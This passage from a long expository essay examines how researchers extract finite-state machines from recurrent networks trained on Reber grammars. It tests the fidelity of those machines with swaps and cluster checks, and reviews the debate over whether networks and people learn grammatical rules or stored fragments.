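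This is good evidence that stable clusters are possible in Elman's design, but weaker evidence about the Carnegie Mellon networks, which were trained without such noise. A unit trained without the noise used its whole range from −1 to 1.

### Testing whether a small machine exists

Some networks fit their training strings without behaving like any finite-state machine. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) developed a test for this that applies minimisation directly to the hidden states the network can reach. The test first divides these states into accepted and rejected groups, then splits the groups until no transitions conflict.

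If the procedure stops, the current group and the input symbol always determine the next group, so the resulting machine matches the network on every string. If the procedure never stops, no finite-state machine matches the network on every string. A computer can't examine a continuous space exactly, so Blair and Pollack ran the procedure on two grids, with 200 and 500 points to a side. A machine that stays the same size on the finer grid suggests that the network's language is regular, meaning that a finite-state machine can recognise it. If the machine is much larger on the finer grid, that suggests the language is not regular.

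They trained one network on each of Tomita's seven sets of strings. Each network had two state units and a separate set of weights for each input symbol:

| Network | Largest machine, coarse grid | Largest machine, fine grid | Smallest machine Tomita found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, on learning its strings | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, later | 4 | 4 | 4 |
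| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, on learning its strings | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, later | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Networks 2, 3 and 7 were still not regular after 10,000 epochs, although they classified all their training strings correctly. A small machine extracted from one of these networks could only approximate it. Network 4 changed between epochs 371 and 372, although its weights moved a total distance of only 0.004. Two almost identical sets of weights can therefore need very different descriptions.

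Network 5 is a difficult case for cluster trees because its hidden states look like scattered points with no obvious groups. The test still found a machine with seven states, so the absence of clusters is poor evidence that a network has no finite-state description.

Blair and Pollack call the results strong empirical evidence, not a proof. Tomita's training sets are also small, and fuller ones might have kept the networks closer to regular languages. The grid is practical only for tiny networks, because 500 points per side with fifteen units makes about 3 × 10^40 points in total. For larger networks, a rough substitute is to repeat the extraction with two, four and eight times as many clusters. If the minimised machine keeps growing, the smaller versions were approximations.

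Noise limits how far a real network can depart from a finite-state machine. Wiles, Blair and Bodén explain in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that a network processing a non-regular language depends on ever finer divisions of its state space, which noise blurs. They cite proofs that no recurrent network can process such a language robustly. The network's errors become gradually more frequent as its input gets longer.

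### Categories that come from the observer

Kolen's second objection concerns the labels. For example, an observer might check a white dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals, writing r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left. If the wheel makes a tenth of a turn between checks, the record is five r's, five l's, five r's and so on. If it makes an eleventh of a turn, one run has six letters and the other has five. Together, the records of wheels turning at many speeds form a language in which a run of r's precedes a run of l's of nearly the same length.

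No finite-state machine can recognise that language, because it would need a different state for every possible run length. The language is context-free, the next class up, which a machine with a stack can handle. If the observer uses three regions instead of two, the record contains three runs of nearly equal length, and the language becomes context-sensitive, a higher class still, even though the wheels haven't changed. Kolen concludes that the class is a property of how the system is observed, and that the researcher's bias determines whether a system counts as a finite-state machine.

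The wheel example is an imperfect comparison for a trained network. One wheel at one speed produces at most three kinds of two-run record, which a finite-state machine could list. Run lengths are unlimited only when the observer pools wheels of every speed, whereas a trained network is a single system with fixed weights. The task also fixes much of what an observer of the Reber network might otherwise choose, including the letters and the meaning of each output unit.

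The observer chooses the cut-off that turns graded predictions into yes-or-no answers, and different cut-offs can produce different machines. Repeating the extraction at several cut-offs shows how much the extracted machine depends on that choice.

Kolen accepts extraction when the goal is the finite-state machine itself. An engineer can train a network, extract the machine and throw the network away, and how the network worked doesn't matter. He objects to offering the machine as an explanation of the network.

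### Why agreement is hard to prove

Such an explanation would be secure if someone could prove that the machine and the network agree on every string. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) studies when this is possible for networks and machines that assign a probability to each string.

| Question | Assumptions about the network | Answer |
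|---|---|---|
| Do the two agree on every string? | One hidden layer of ReLUs, rational weights, unlimited precision | Undecidable |
| Do they agree on every string up to a given length? | The same | Decidable, but exponentially slow in the worst case |
| Do they differ by more than c on any string? | Probabilities that add up to 1, any computable activation function | Decidable |
| Do they differ by more than c on any string up to a given length? | The same | NP-hard, so probably slow in the worst case |

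"Undecidable" means no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. The proof uses a network that simulates a computer program, one step for each letter a it reads. While the program runs, the network gives probability 1/2 to another a and 1/2 to the end of the string. A one-state machine gives these same probabilities at every step. The two are equivalent exactly when the program never stops, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops.

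We can answer the third question because the string probabilities sum to 1 in both the network and the machine. If we list strings one by one, the listed strings will eventually have a total probability above 1 − c in both. Each remaining string then has a probability below c in both, so the two can't differ on it by more than c.

These results do not rule out checking a particular trained network. The undecidable cases include networks deliberately built to simulate programs. Marzouk and de la Higuera also leave the first question open for logistic and tanh units, which covers the Carnegie Mellon networks. On a real computer, precision is limited, so the number of states is finite and an exhaustive check is possible in principle. But fifteen 32-bit activations allow up to 2^480 states, which is too many to check in practice. Fidelity on a sample of strings is therefore usually the best evidence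 available.

### Information that is present but unused

A cluster tree can't show whether the differences between hidden states affect the predictions. Swapping states, or parts of them, can.

Begin with whole states. Stop the network after one history, replace its hidden state with one recorded after another history, and let it continue. Do this for pairs from the same cluster and for pairs from different clusters. With y(w, h) for the outputs after reading continuation w from state h:

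```
D(h, k) = average over continuations w of ‖ y(w, h) − y(w, k) ‖
ratio   = average D within clusters / average D between clusters
```

A ratio near 0 means that the clusters capture the differences that affect prediction, and a ratio near 1 means that they don't. The comparison should include the empty continuation so that it covers the very next prediction. For example, in the large V cluster of the network with the eight-letter limit, a swap could turn a prediction of V or P into a prediction of the end marker, which would raise the ratio.

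In a simple recurrent network, however, only the hidden state passes from one step to the next. If the whole hidden state is replaced with one from another history, the network must then behave exactly as it would have after that other history. The swap therefore adds nothing to a comparison of how the network responds to the same continuations after each history. That comparison tests whether the network treats all the histories in a cluster as equivalent, which Wiles and colleagues require of a single functional state.

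A slightly stronger test replaces a state with the centroid, the mean of its cluster. Often no history produces exactly the centroid, so the test shows whether points between the recorded states work the same way. The centroid of the large V cluster would probably fail, because it lies between states that need different predictions.

To learn whether the network uses one particular piece of information, you have to swap only that piece. It is seldom stored in a unit of its own. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduces a method called distributed alignment search, which looks for a rotation Q of the space that gathers the information into a few coordinates:

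```
z  = Q h                          rotate both hidden states
z' = donor's values for the chosen coordinates,
     the original values for the rest
h' = Qᵀ z'                        rotate back and continue
```

The researcher also needs a symbolic algorithm that predicts the effect of each swap. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network does what the algorithm predicts.

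The embedded Reber grammar would suit this test well. Each string ends with the letter it began with, so an algorithm for the grammar needs two variables, the first letter and the current node of the embedded string. If we replaced only the first-letter part of the state after TPV with that of the state after PTX, the network should still predict P or V next, as the embedded string requires. If V follows and completes the embedded string, the network should then predict a final P instead of T. Replacing the whole state would instead make it predict X or S next.

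Gradient descent chooses Q to make the swaps succeed, so a high score on the swaps used for the search proves little. The score needs to come from new swaps, and it helps to compare it with the score for swaps of the same size in random directions.

Researchers have carried out parts of this programme on recurrent networks. Oliva and Lago-Fernández started their networks from every recorded point in a cluster and gave each the same symbol. All the resulting states fell into one cluster, so the starting point didn't affect the transition. This amounts to swapping states within a cluster. They didn't also swap states between clusters, and their clusters were tight and came from networks trained with noise, which made success more likely.

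Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did something close to the centroid test. They inserted a component into recurrent networks that play Atari games, which converts the continuous memory into one of a limited number of discrete values. Three memory states and ten kinds of observation were enough for perfect play in Pong, so the task needs very little memory. It is less clear how much memory the original network used, since a network can keep distinctions that the game doesn't require.

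*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) applies partial swaps to recurrent networks as well, using distributed alignment search on two gated designs, GRUs and LSTMs. It alters the hidden state at a single time step and compares the network's later behaviour with what a symbolic algorithm would do after the same change. For an LSTM, the swap has to include both of the vectors that the network carries forward, because changing only one would leave the old information in the other.

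### Large distances and easy features

The highest division in a tree is the easiest to see, but it is not necessarily the most important one for the network. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a counterexample, a network that received a list of binary inputs and output two features of them independently. One feature was easy, a simple linear function of the inputs, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network got both right on new data.

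In the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the main principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no visible effect of the hard one. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one.

Distances between states have the same bias. Suppose each feature has two equally common values and the features vary in independent directions. If the easy feature accounts for ten times as much variance as the hard one, changing it moves the state about √10, or 3.2, times as far. A cluster tree would probably split on the easy feature first and on the hard one low in each branch, where the remaining 45% of the variance could easily obscure the split.

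*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) traces the bias it reports to several causes. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features they learn first account for more of the variance. Training on the hard feature beforehand reduced the difference in variance between easy and hard features but did not eliminate it. The other main cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

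The bias also affects comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues compared a network trained on both features with networks trained on only one. By a standard measure of representational similarity, the network trained on both was very similar to those that computed only the easy feature and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard feature were not particularly similar to each other.

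The main example uses a feed-forward network. The researchers found similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, and report that a feature's position in a time sequence can also produce a bias, but they don't demonstrate this in a simple recurrent network. The older experiments make such a bias plausible in recurrent networks, because the first letter in the embedded grammar decided the final prediction but changed the hidden state only slightly.

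Large distances between hidden states can still be meaningful. The 2024 study found that the bias influences which features a model uses when it later learns another classification task. For the original task, it is safer to compare states by their effects. This involves recording the outputs after a fixed set of continuations, joining them into one long vector for each history, and clustering those vectors. If two histories are far apart in the hidden-state tree but close together in the output tree, the distance between their hidden states reflects something that the tested predictions don't depend on.

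### One training run is not enough

The Carnegie Mellon group's single tree for the fifteen-unit network might have looked different with other starting weights. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports several tasks on which recurrent networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions. Once the dynamics were simplified, the solutions fell into a few types.

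The training objective can also change the solution a network learns. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) analyses a model that has to recall a stimulus. Favouring small weights leads to a minimal solution that stores the stimulus along a single direction, while favouring low activity leads to one that spreads it over many directions and briefly amplifies it. Both solutions remember the stimulus, but a cluster tree of the first would probably be much easier to read.

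*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), by contrast, argues that training favours simple solutions, sometimes so strongly that separate networks learn effectively the same one. It cites 2019 work by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues, in which networks with different architectures had hidden states that looked different but often moved between the same arrangement of fixed points.

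These findings are compatible because they concern different levels of description. Two networks can arrange their hidden states differently and still go through the same transitions, as the three-unit and fifteen-unit Reber networks may have done. When two trees differ, it is therefore worth comparing the minimised machines before concluding that the networks work differently.

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* calls for statistical validation over several independent runs. For cluster trees, a simple check is to train ten or more networks and count, for each pair of histories, the share of runs in which they fall in the same cluster. This avoids having to match hidden units across networks, where they have no common order. Three runs are too few, because a grouping that occurs in only half of all runs would still appear in all three one time in eight.

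### A checklist

Most of these checks need only recorded states and some more runs of the network. The swaps also require restarting the network from an altered state.

| Claim | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster is one state | Conflicting transitions return after every split | Feed the same letters from many of its states, and compare distances and predictions |
| The network has a finite-state description | The minimised machine grows as the clusters get finer | Extract at several resolutions |
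| The categories come from the network | A new cut-off produces a different machine | Repeat the extraction at several cut-offs |
| The machine matches the network | The test strings are short or mostly easy to reject | Measure fidelity on near misses and long strings |
| The network uses a distinction | Changing it leaves later predictions the same | Swap only that part of the state, with random directions as a control |
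| The largest division matters most | A small difference decides a later prediction | Cluster the outputs after a fixed set of continuations |
| The tree is typical | It comes from one training run | Count shared clusters over ten or more runs |
| Training produced the clusters | The untrained network has them too | Run the same strings through the initial weights |
| The averages show word classes | Individual states don't group by word | Cluster single occurrences |

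## Whether the network knows the grammar as rules

A network that passes every behavioural test and has a cluster for each node has learned the rules of the grammar in the sense that its predictions follow them. The dispute is over whether it contains anything that corresponds to a single rule, such as "from node 1, X leads to node 3".

Cleeremans (1997), in *Principles for Implicit Learning*, explains the difference with two thermostats. In one, the wiring turns on the furnace when the temperature drops below a set point. In the other, a computer program does this by applying a written rule. The two behave identically, but only the second contains a rule that exists apart from the machinery and that the program could also use for another purpose. Cleeremans calls such an item an object of representation. He defines knowledge as implicit when it influences processing at a given time without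 having the properties that would make it such an object.

### Testing the network against a written rule

A program that stores the Reber grammar as a table has explicit rules in this sense. Cleeremans's own example is Ling and Marinov's 1994 model of how people learn sequences, which builds a decision tree from its experience and then turns the tree into if-then rules. Such rules have an effect only when a separate procedure reads them, so it would be easy to add another procedure that reads them for a different purpose, such as justifying each decision.

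| What an explicit rule allows | Program with a table | Reber network |
|---|---|---|
| It stands for one thing | Each arrow has its own entry | Hidden states stand for nodes approximately, but no weight stands for an arrow |
| You can change it alone | Edit one entry | Changing a weight affects several arrows |
| Other procedures can use it | Search the table backwards for everything that leads to node 3 | The weights only run forwards, one letter at a time |
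| The system can report it | Print the entry | The outputs are predictions of the next letter |

Relabeling the arrow from node 1 to node 3 with P instead of X takes one edit to the table. You could train the network further on strings from the new grammar, but that could also change how it handles other arrows.

The nodes come closer to being explicit than the arrows do. The hidden state after BTX is a pattern of activity that the network copies and uses in its next step, and Cleeremans accepts that recurrent networks can use their internal states this way. But only the context weights and the output weights act on that pattern, each in one fixed way.

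The arrows exist only in the weights. Smolensky (1988) notes that researchers usually regard a network's weights as encoding its knowledge, and that the weights play the role of a program in a conventional computer. A conventional program can read another program as data, but no part of the Reber network takes the weights as input.

### Categories that vary with context

Elman argues that hidden states are symbolic in the sense that they refer to other things, but unlike ordinary symbols, they vary with context. A program uses the same symbol for node 1 every time it gets there, while the network's state at node 1 is slightly different after BT than after BTS.

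Elman considers the objection that hidden states that vary with context could produce a separate representation of John for every context in which he appears, and so infinitely many Johns. He thinks the variation is useful because a hidden state can identify both the category and the particular occurrence, while a symbolic system often needs an extra index to record which John is meant. The variation is also orderly. In his word network, the states for "boy" differed between contexts in much the same way as the states for "girl".

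This works because training fits the output and context weights to the whole range of states for a category. A new process attached to the network later would have to learn that range, whereas if the category had a fixed symbol, it would only have to recognise that symbol.

### Whether the states have parts

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn set a stricter requirement in 1988. They argued that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because both thoughts contain the same symbolic parts and mental processes operate on those parts. If a network's states have no such parts, it could just as easily have one of these abilities without the other.

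Tim van Gelder replied in 1990 by separating two ways of building a whole from parts, as Cleeremans explains. In concatenation, the parts remain in the whole, as the letters do in a written word. In functional composition, a systematic procedure combines the parts, but the result need not contain them. Gödel numbering is an example. Let T be 1, S be 2 and X be 3, and use these numbers as powers of the primes 2, 3 and 5:

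```
TXS = 2¹ × 3³ × 5² = 1350
TSX = 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2250
```

Factorising 1350 recovers the letters in order, even though no X appears in the number itself. Van Gelder suggested, and Elman agrees, that a network's processes could act on such wholes directly, without first extracting the parts.

The Reber network builds its states systematically, since the same equation combines the old state with each new letter. But the traces of old letters fade, so at any fixed precision the early letters eventually can't be recovered, as they always can from a Gödel number. Smolensky's reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn fits this better, because he holds that a network's states have constituents only approximately. The best example from the Carnegie Mellon experiments is the network trained on the embedded grammar, whose states reflected both the first letter and the position in the embedded string, though neither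 had units of its own.

These replies explain how a network could be systematic, but they do not show that training will make it so. Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, argues that standard feedforward and recurrent networks cannot support strong systematicity when each item has its own input and output unit. Strong systematicity means, roughly, handling a familiar item in positions where it never occurred in training. The Reber network has one unit per letter, so its input weights for T are separate from those for P, and it has to learn about each letter from the strings where that letter occurs.

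### What people learn from the same kind of strings

Reber's original experiments raised a similar question about people. *Computational Models of Implicit learning*, by Cleeremans and Dienes, describes how he asked people to memorise strings from a grammar and only afterwards told them that the strings followed rules. The participants then classified new strings better than chance but could not describe the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously abstracted the structure of the grammar.

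Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, proposed that people had mostly learned which pairs of letters occur. They used another of Reber's grammars, with the letters M, R, T, V and X. In their first experiment, some people studied 20 whole strings for ten minutes, while others studied only a list of the pairs in those strings. The list could not show which letters may begin a string, so this comparison excludes test strings with an illegal first letter. On the remaining strings, the people who had studied whole strings classified 59.3% correctly, and those who had studied pairs classified 61.0% correctly.

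The second experiment compared two kinds of illegal string. Some contained a pair that never occurs in the grammar, and others contained only legal pairs, with one in the wrong place. The score was the percentage of illegal strings rejected minus the percentage of legal strings rejected, so guessing gives 0. People scored 19.6 on the first kind and 7.0 on the second.

In the third experiment, people rated how sure they were that they had seen each of the 25 possible pairs. Perruchet and Pacteau used the ratings to simulate a judge who rejects any string containing an unrecognised pair. On the test from the first experiment, the simulated score was 18.9 and the real one 17.2.

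This is good evidence that knowledge of pairs is enough for typical performance, but weaker evidence that people who study whole strings rely on pairs. The group that studied pairs was told before the test that legal strings were made of pairs from the list, which gave them a method the others had to find for themselves. The simulation also matched the average of a different group of people, who could have reached a similar average by different means. Finally, the group that scored 7.0 on misplaced pairs did poorly, but reliably better than people who had studied random strings, so they must have learned something about where pairs can occur, mainly at the start of a string.

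Reber's reply relied on an experiment with anagrams. The frequencies of letter pairs in people's solutions had a correlation of 0.04 with those in the strings they had studied and 0.72 with those in all the strings of the grammar. He took this as a sign of deep knowledge of the grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau point out that the anagrams were scrambled versions of the strings people had not studied. Letters that were rare during study were therefore common in the anagrams, which pushed the solutions towards the frequencies of the whole grammar. Pair frequencies also varied much less in the studied strings, which makes a high correlation harder to get.

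Knowing only which pairs of letters are legal would not be enough for the Carnegie Mellon network's task. TXXS and TXTVV, the near misses suggested earlier, contain only legal pairs and have legal first and last letters, so a judge who knew only pairs would accept both. A list of legal triples, including the start and end markers, would be enough, because two consecutive letters always determine the node. Perfect performance on this grammar therefore doesn't show whether a network knows rules or three-letter fragments.

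### Neither rules nor stored fragments

Cleeremans thinks both sides of this debate make the same mistake of drawing conclusions that don't follow from their evidence. One side infers that people have a rule because their choices fit it, and the other infers that fragments produced those choices because people can recognise them.

Cleeremans illustrates the point with one of Elman's experiments. Elman generated a random sequence of 1,000 consonants, each b, d or g, then replaced every b with "ba", every d with "dii" and every g with "guuu". A simple recurrent network with 20 hidden units learned to predict the next letter over 200 passes through the sequence. Afterwards its error was high on each consonant, which it could not predict, and low on the vowels that followed. A graph of the error looks as if the network had cut the sequence into three kinds of chunk. But Cleeremans describes the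 chunks as "in the eye of the beholder", because the network never stores or retrieves "guuu" as a unit.

He also rejects a sharp division between abstract knowledge and stored examples. He considers a simple recurrent network's representation as abstract as it could be when the network has one cluster for each node. A network with many small clusters, each matching one or a few training examples, is closer to a memory of those examples. He and Dienes place the network's knowledge between learning examples by rote and learning the grammar as a set of statements.

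### A network that appears to use a rule

In 1997, Shanks, Johnstone and Staggs tried to design a task that people could not solve by remembering fragments of strings. Each string had four letters, a dot and four more letters, and each letter before the dot determined the letter in the same position after it. D went with F, G with L and K with X, in either order, as in DFGK.FDLX. The researchers chose the test strings so that people could not tell which were legal from the pairs, triples or longer fragments they shared with the training strings. People who looked for rules, with feedback, did well, and most found the rules, while people who had only memorised strings performed at chance.

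Shanks and colleagues took this as evidence that the task requires abstract rules. In *Rules versus Statistics in Biconditional Grammar Learning*, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2000) then gave the task to a simple recurrent network with 100 hidden units. They trained it on the 18 original strings and tested it on 18 new legal strings and 18 illegal ones, averaging the results of nine runs. They measured the share of total output activation that went to the letter that actually came next. From 50 epochs onwards, this share was reliably higher for legal strings than for illegal ones, although the network had no explicit rules.

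The discrimination was uneven, however. Timmermans and Cleeremans report a value for each letter in each position after 3,000 epochs. Weighting those values by how often each letter occurred gives these averages:

| Position after the dot | Legal strings | Illegal strings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Second | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Third | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Fourth | 0.47 | 0.28 |

A system that applied the pairing rule would score close to 1 in every position of the legal strings. In the third position, this network scored higher on illegal strings than on legal ones. It had trained for too long by then, and the difference between legal and illegal strings had been clearer at 100 epochs. Still, the pattern suggests that the network had mostly learned the particular training strings. Timmermans and Cleeremans note that the first two letters identify each of those strings, and conclude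 that the material could not show whether the network had learned rules or memorized strings.

The network failed to learn a version consisting of two strings, FGGG.DLLL and KGGG.XLLL. After the dot, the output units for D and X both stayed at 0.5, because the network had lost the distinction between the first letters while processing the identical Gs. Longer training might have helped, as it did with PSSSP and TSSST.

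Timmermans and Cleeremans expect anyone to spot the rule in those two strings. The network fails on the version that people should find easy, and has some success on the version where people who only memorised strings performed at chance. The simulation shows that a system can distinguish legal from illegal strings in this task without explicit rules, but the network did not learn to do so the way people did.

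### The same grammar in new letters

A written rule can apply to new symbols. If M, F, K, L and D replace T, P, S, X and V, the string TSXXTVPS becomes MKLLMDFK. Reber reported in 1969 that people who had learned strings in one set of letters could classify strings from the same grammar in another set.

The standard simple recurrent network can't apply what it has learned about a grammar to new letters. Cleeremans and Dienes explain that the knowledge in its weights is linked to particular letters. Input units for new letters would have untrained weights, so they would put the hidden units into arbitrary states. If the output layer had included units for those letters during training, their activations would have been pushed towards 0, since the letters never came next. Gary Marcus regards the failure to generalise beyond the training material as a general problem for such networks.

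Dienes, Altmann and Gao addressed it in 1999 by adding a layer between the input units and the hidden units:

```
1. train the whole network on strings in the first set of letters
2. freeze the weights from the added layer and the context units
   to the hidden units
3. connect input and output units for the second set of letters
4. train only the new connections
```

The frozen weights encode structure that does not depend on either set of letters, so the network only has to learn how the new letters fit into that structure. After it did, its performance resembled people's in several details. This is evidence that at least some of what a recurrent network learns about a grammar can be separated from the letters.

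But the researchers, not the network, separated that knowledge by deciding which weights to freeze and when to connect the new units. Cleeremans and Dienes call the freezing simplistic. They also warn that fitting the human results is a weak test because the model has many adjustable settings, although the required behaviour did not depend on a narrow choice of settings.

Transfer doesn't prove that people use rules either. The strings TSXXTVPS and MKLLMDFK repeat letters in the same places, so a person could classify some new strings by their pattern of repetition. Timmermans and Cleeremans describe a similar dispute about infants. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds syllables in an ABB pattern, such as "gatiti" and "linana". The infants then listened longer to "wofewo", which broke the pattern, than to "wofefe", although the syllables in both were new. Marcus concluded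 that infants can represent algebraic rules. James McClelland and David Plaut replied that the old and new syllables could overlap in the infants' learned internal representations, even if they didn't overlap in the raw input.

### Knowledge in the system and knowledge to the system

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993) say in *The Cognizer's Innards* that what a network learns is knowledge "in the system" but not yet knowledge "to the system" (quoted in Dennett, 1993, *Learning & Labeling*). This distinction fits these results. Training mixes together everything the network knows about a task, so using one part independently of the rest is practically impossible. Dennett compares this to a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest without understanding the evolutionary purpose of doing so.

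*Beyond modularity* proposes that human development gradually turns the first kind of knowledge into the second, through a process called representational redescription. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith think that language is a product of this capacity. Dennett suggests that the capacity may depend on language, beginning with children repeating words they only half understand. Brook's thesis, *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*, examined claims that networks can model the process. It found that such models had largely not addressed how knowledge becomes flexible and transferable.

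People can also have knowledge that only some tasks reveal. Cleeremans and Dienes describe a 1996 experiment by Jiménez, Méndez and Cleeremans, in which people reacted to a structured sequence and later tried to generate it. Some of what they had learned affected their reaction times but did not appear in the sequences they generated. This is better evidence of inaccessible knowledge than a failure to state the rules, because people may forget or omit things when they describe what they know.

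For the Reber network, the researcher does the redescription, using their own copy of the grammar to label the cluster tree. The network doesn't use these labels. The extracted machine is only one of several descriptions that fit the network's behaviour. Once a network has learned the grammar perfectly, a machine with six states, a machine with ten and a list of legal triples all match its behaviour on every string. A match alone therefore can't show that the network contains the six-state machine.

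A researcher can print the extracted machine, change one arrow, search it backwards, or replace its letters and use it on the new strings immediately. The network's own knowledge can't be used in any of these ways, so the network would still need training before it could handle the new letters.
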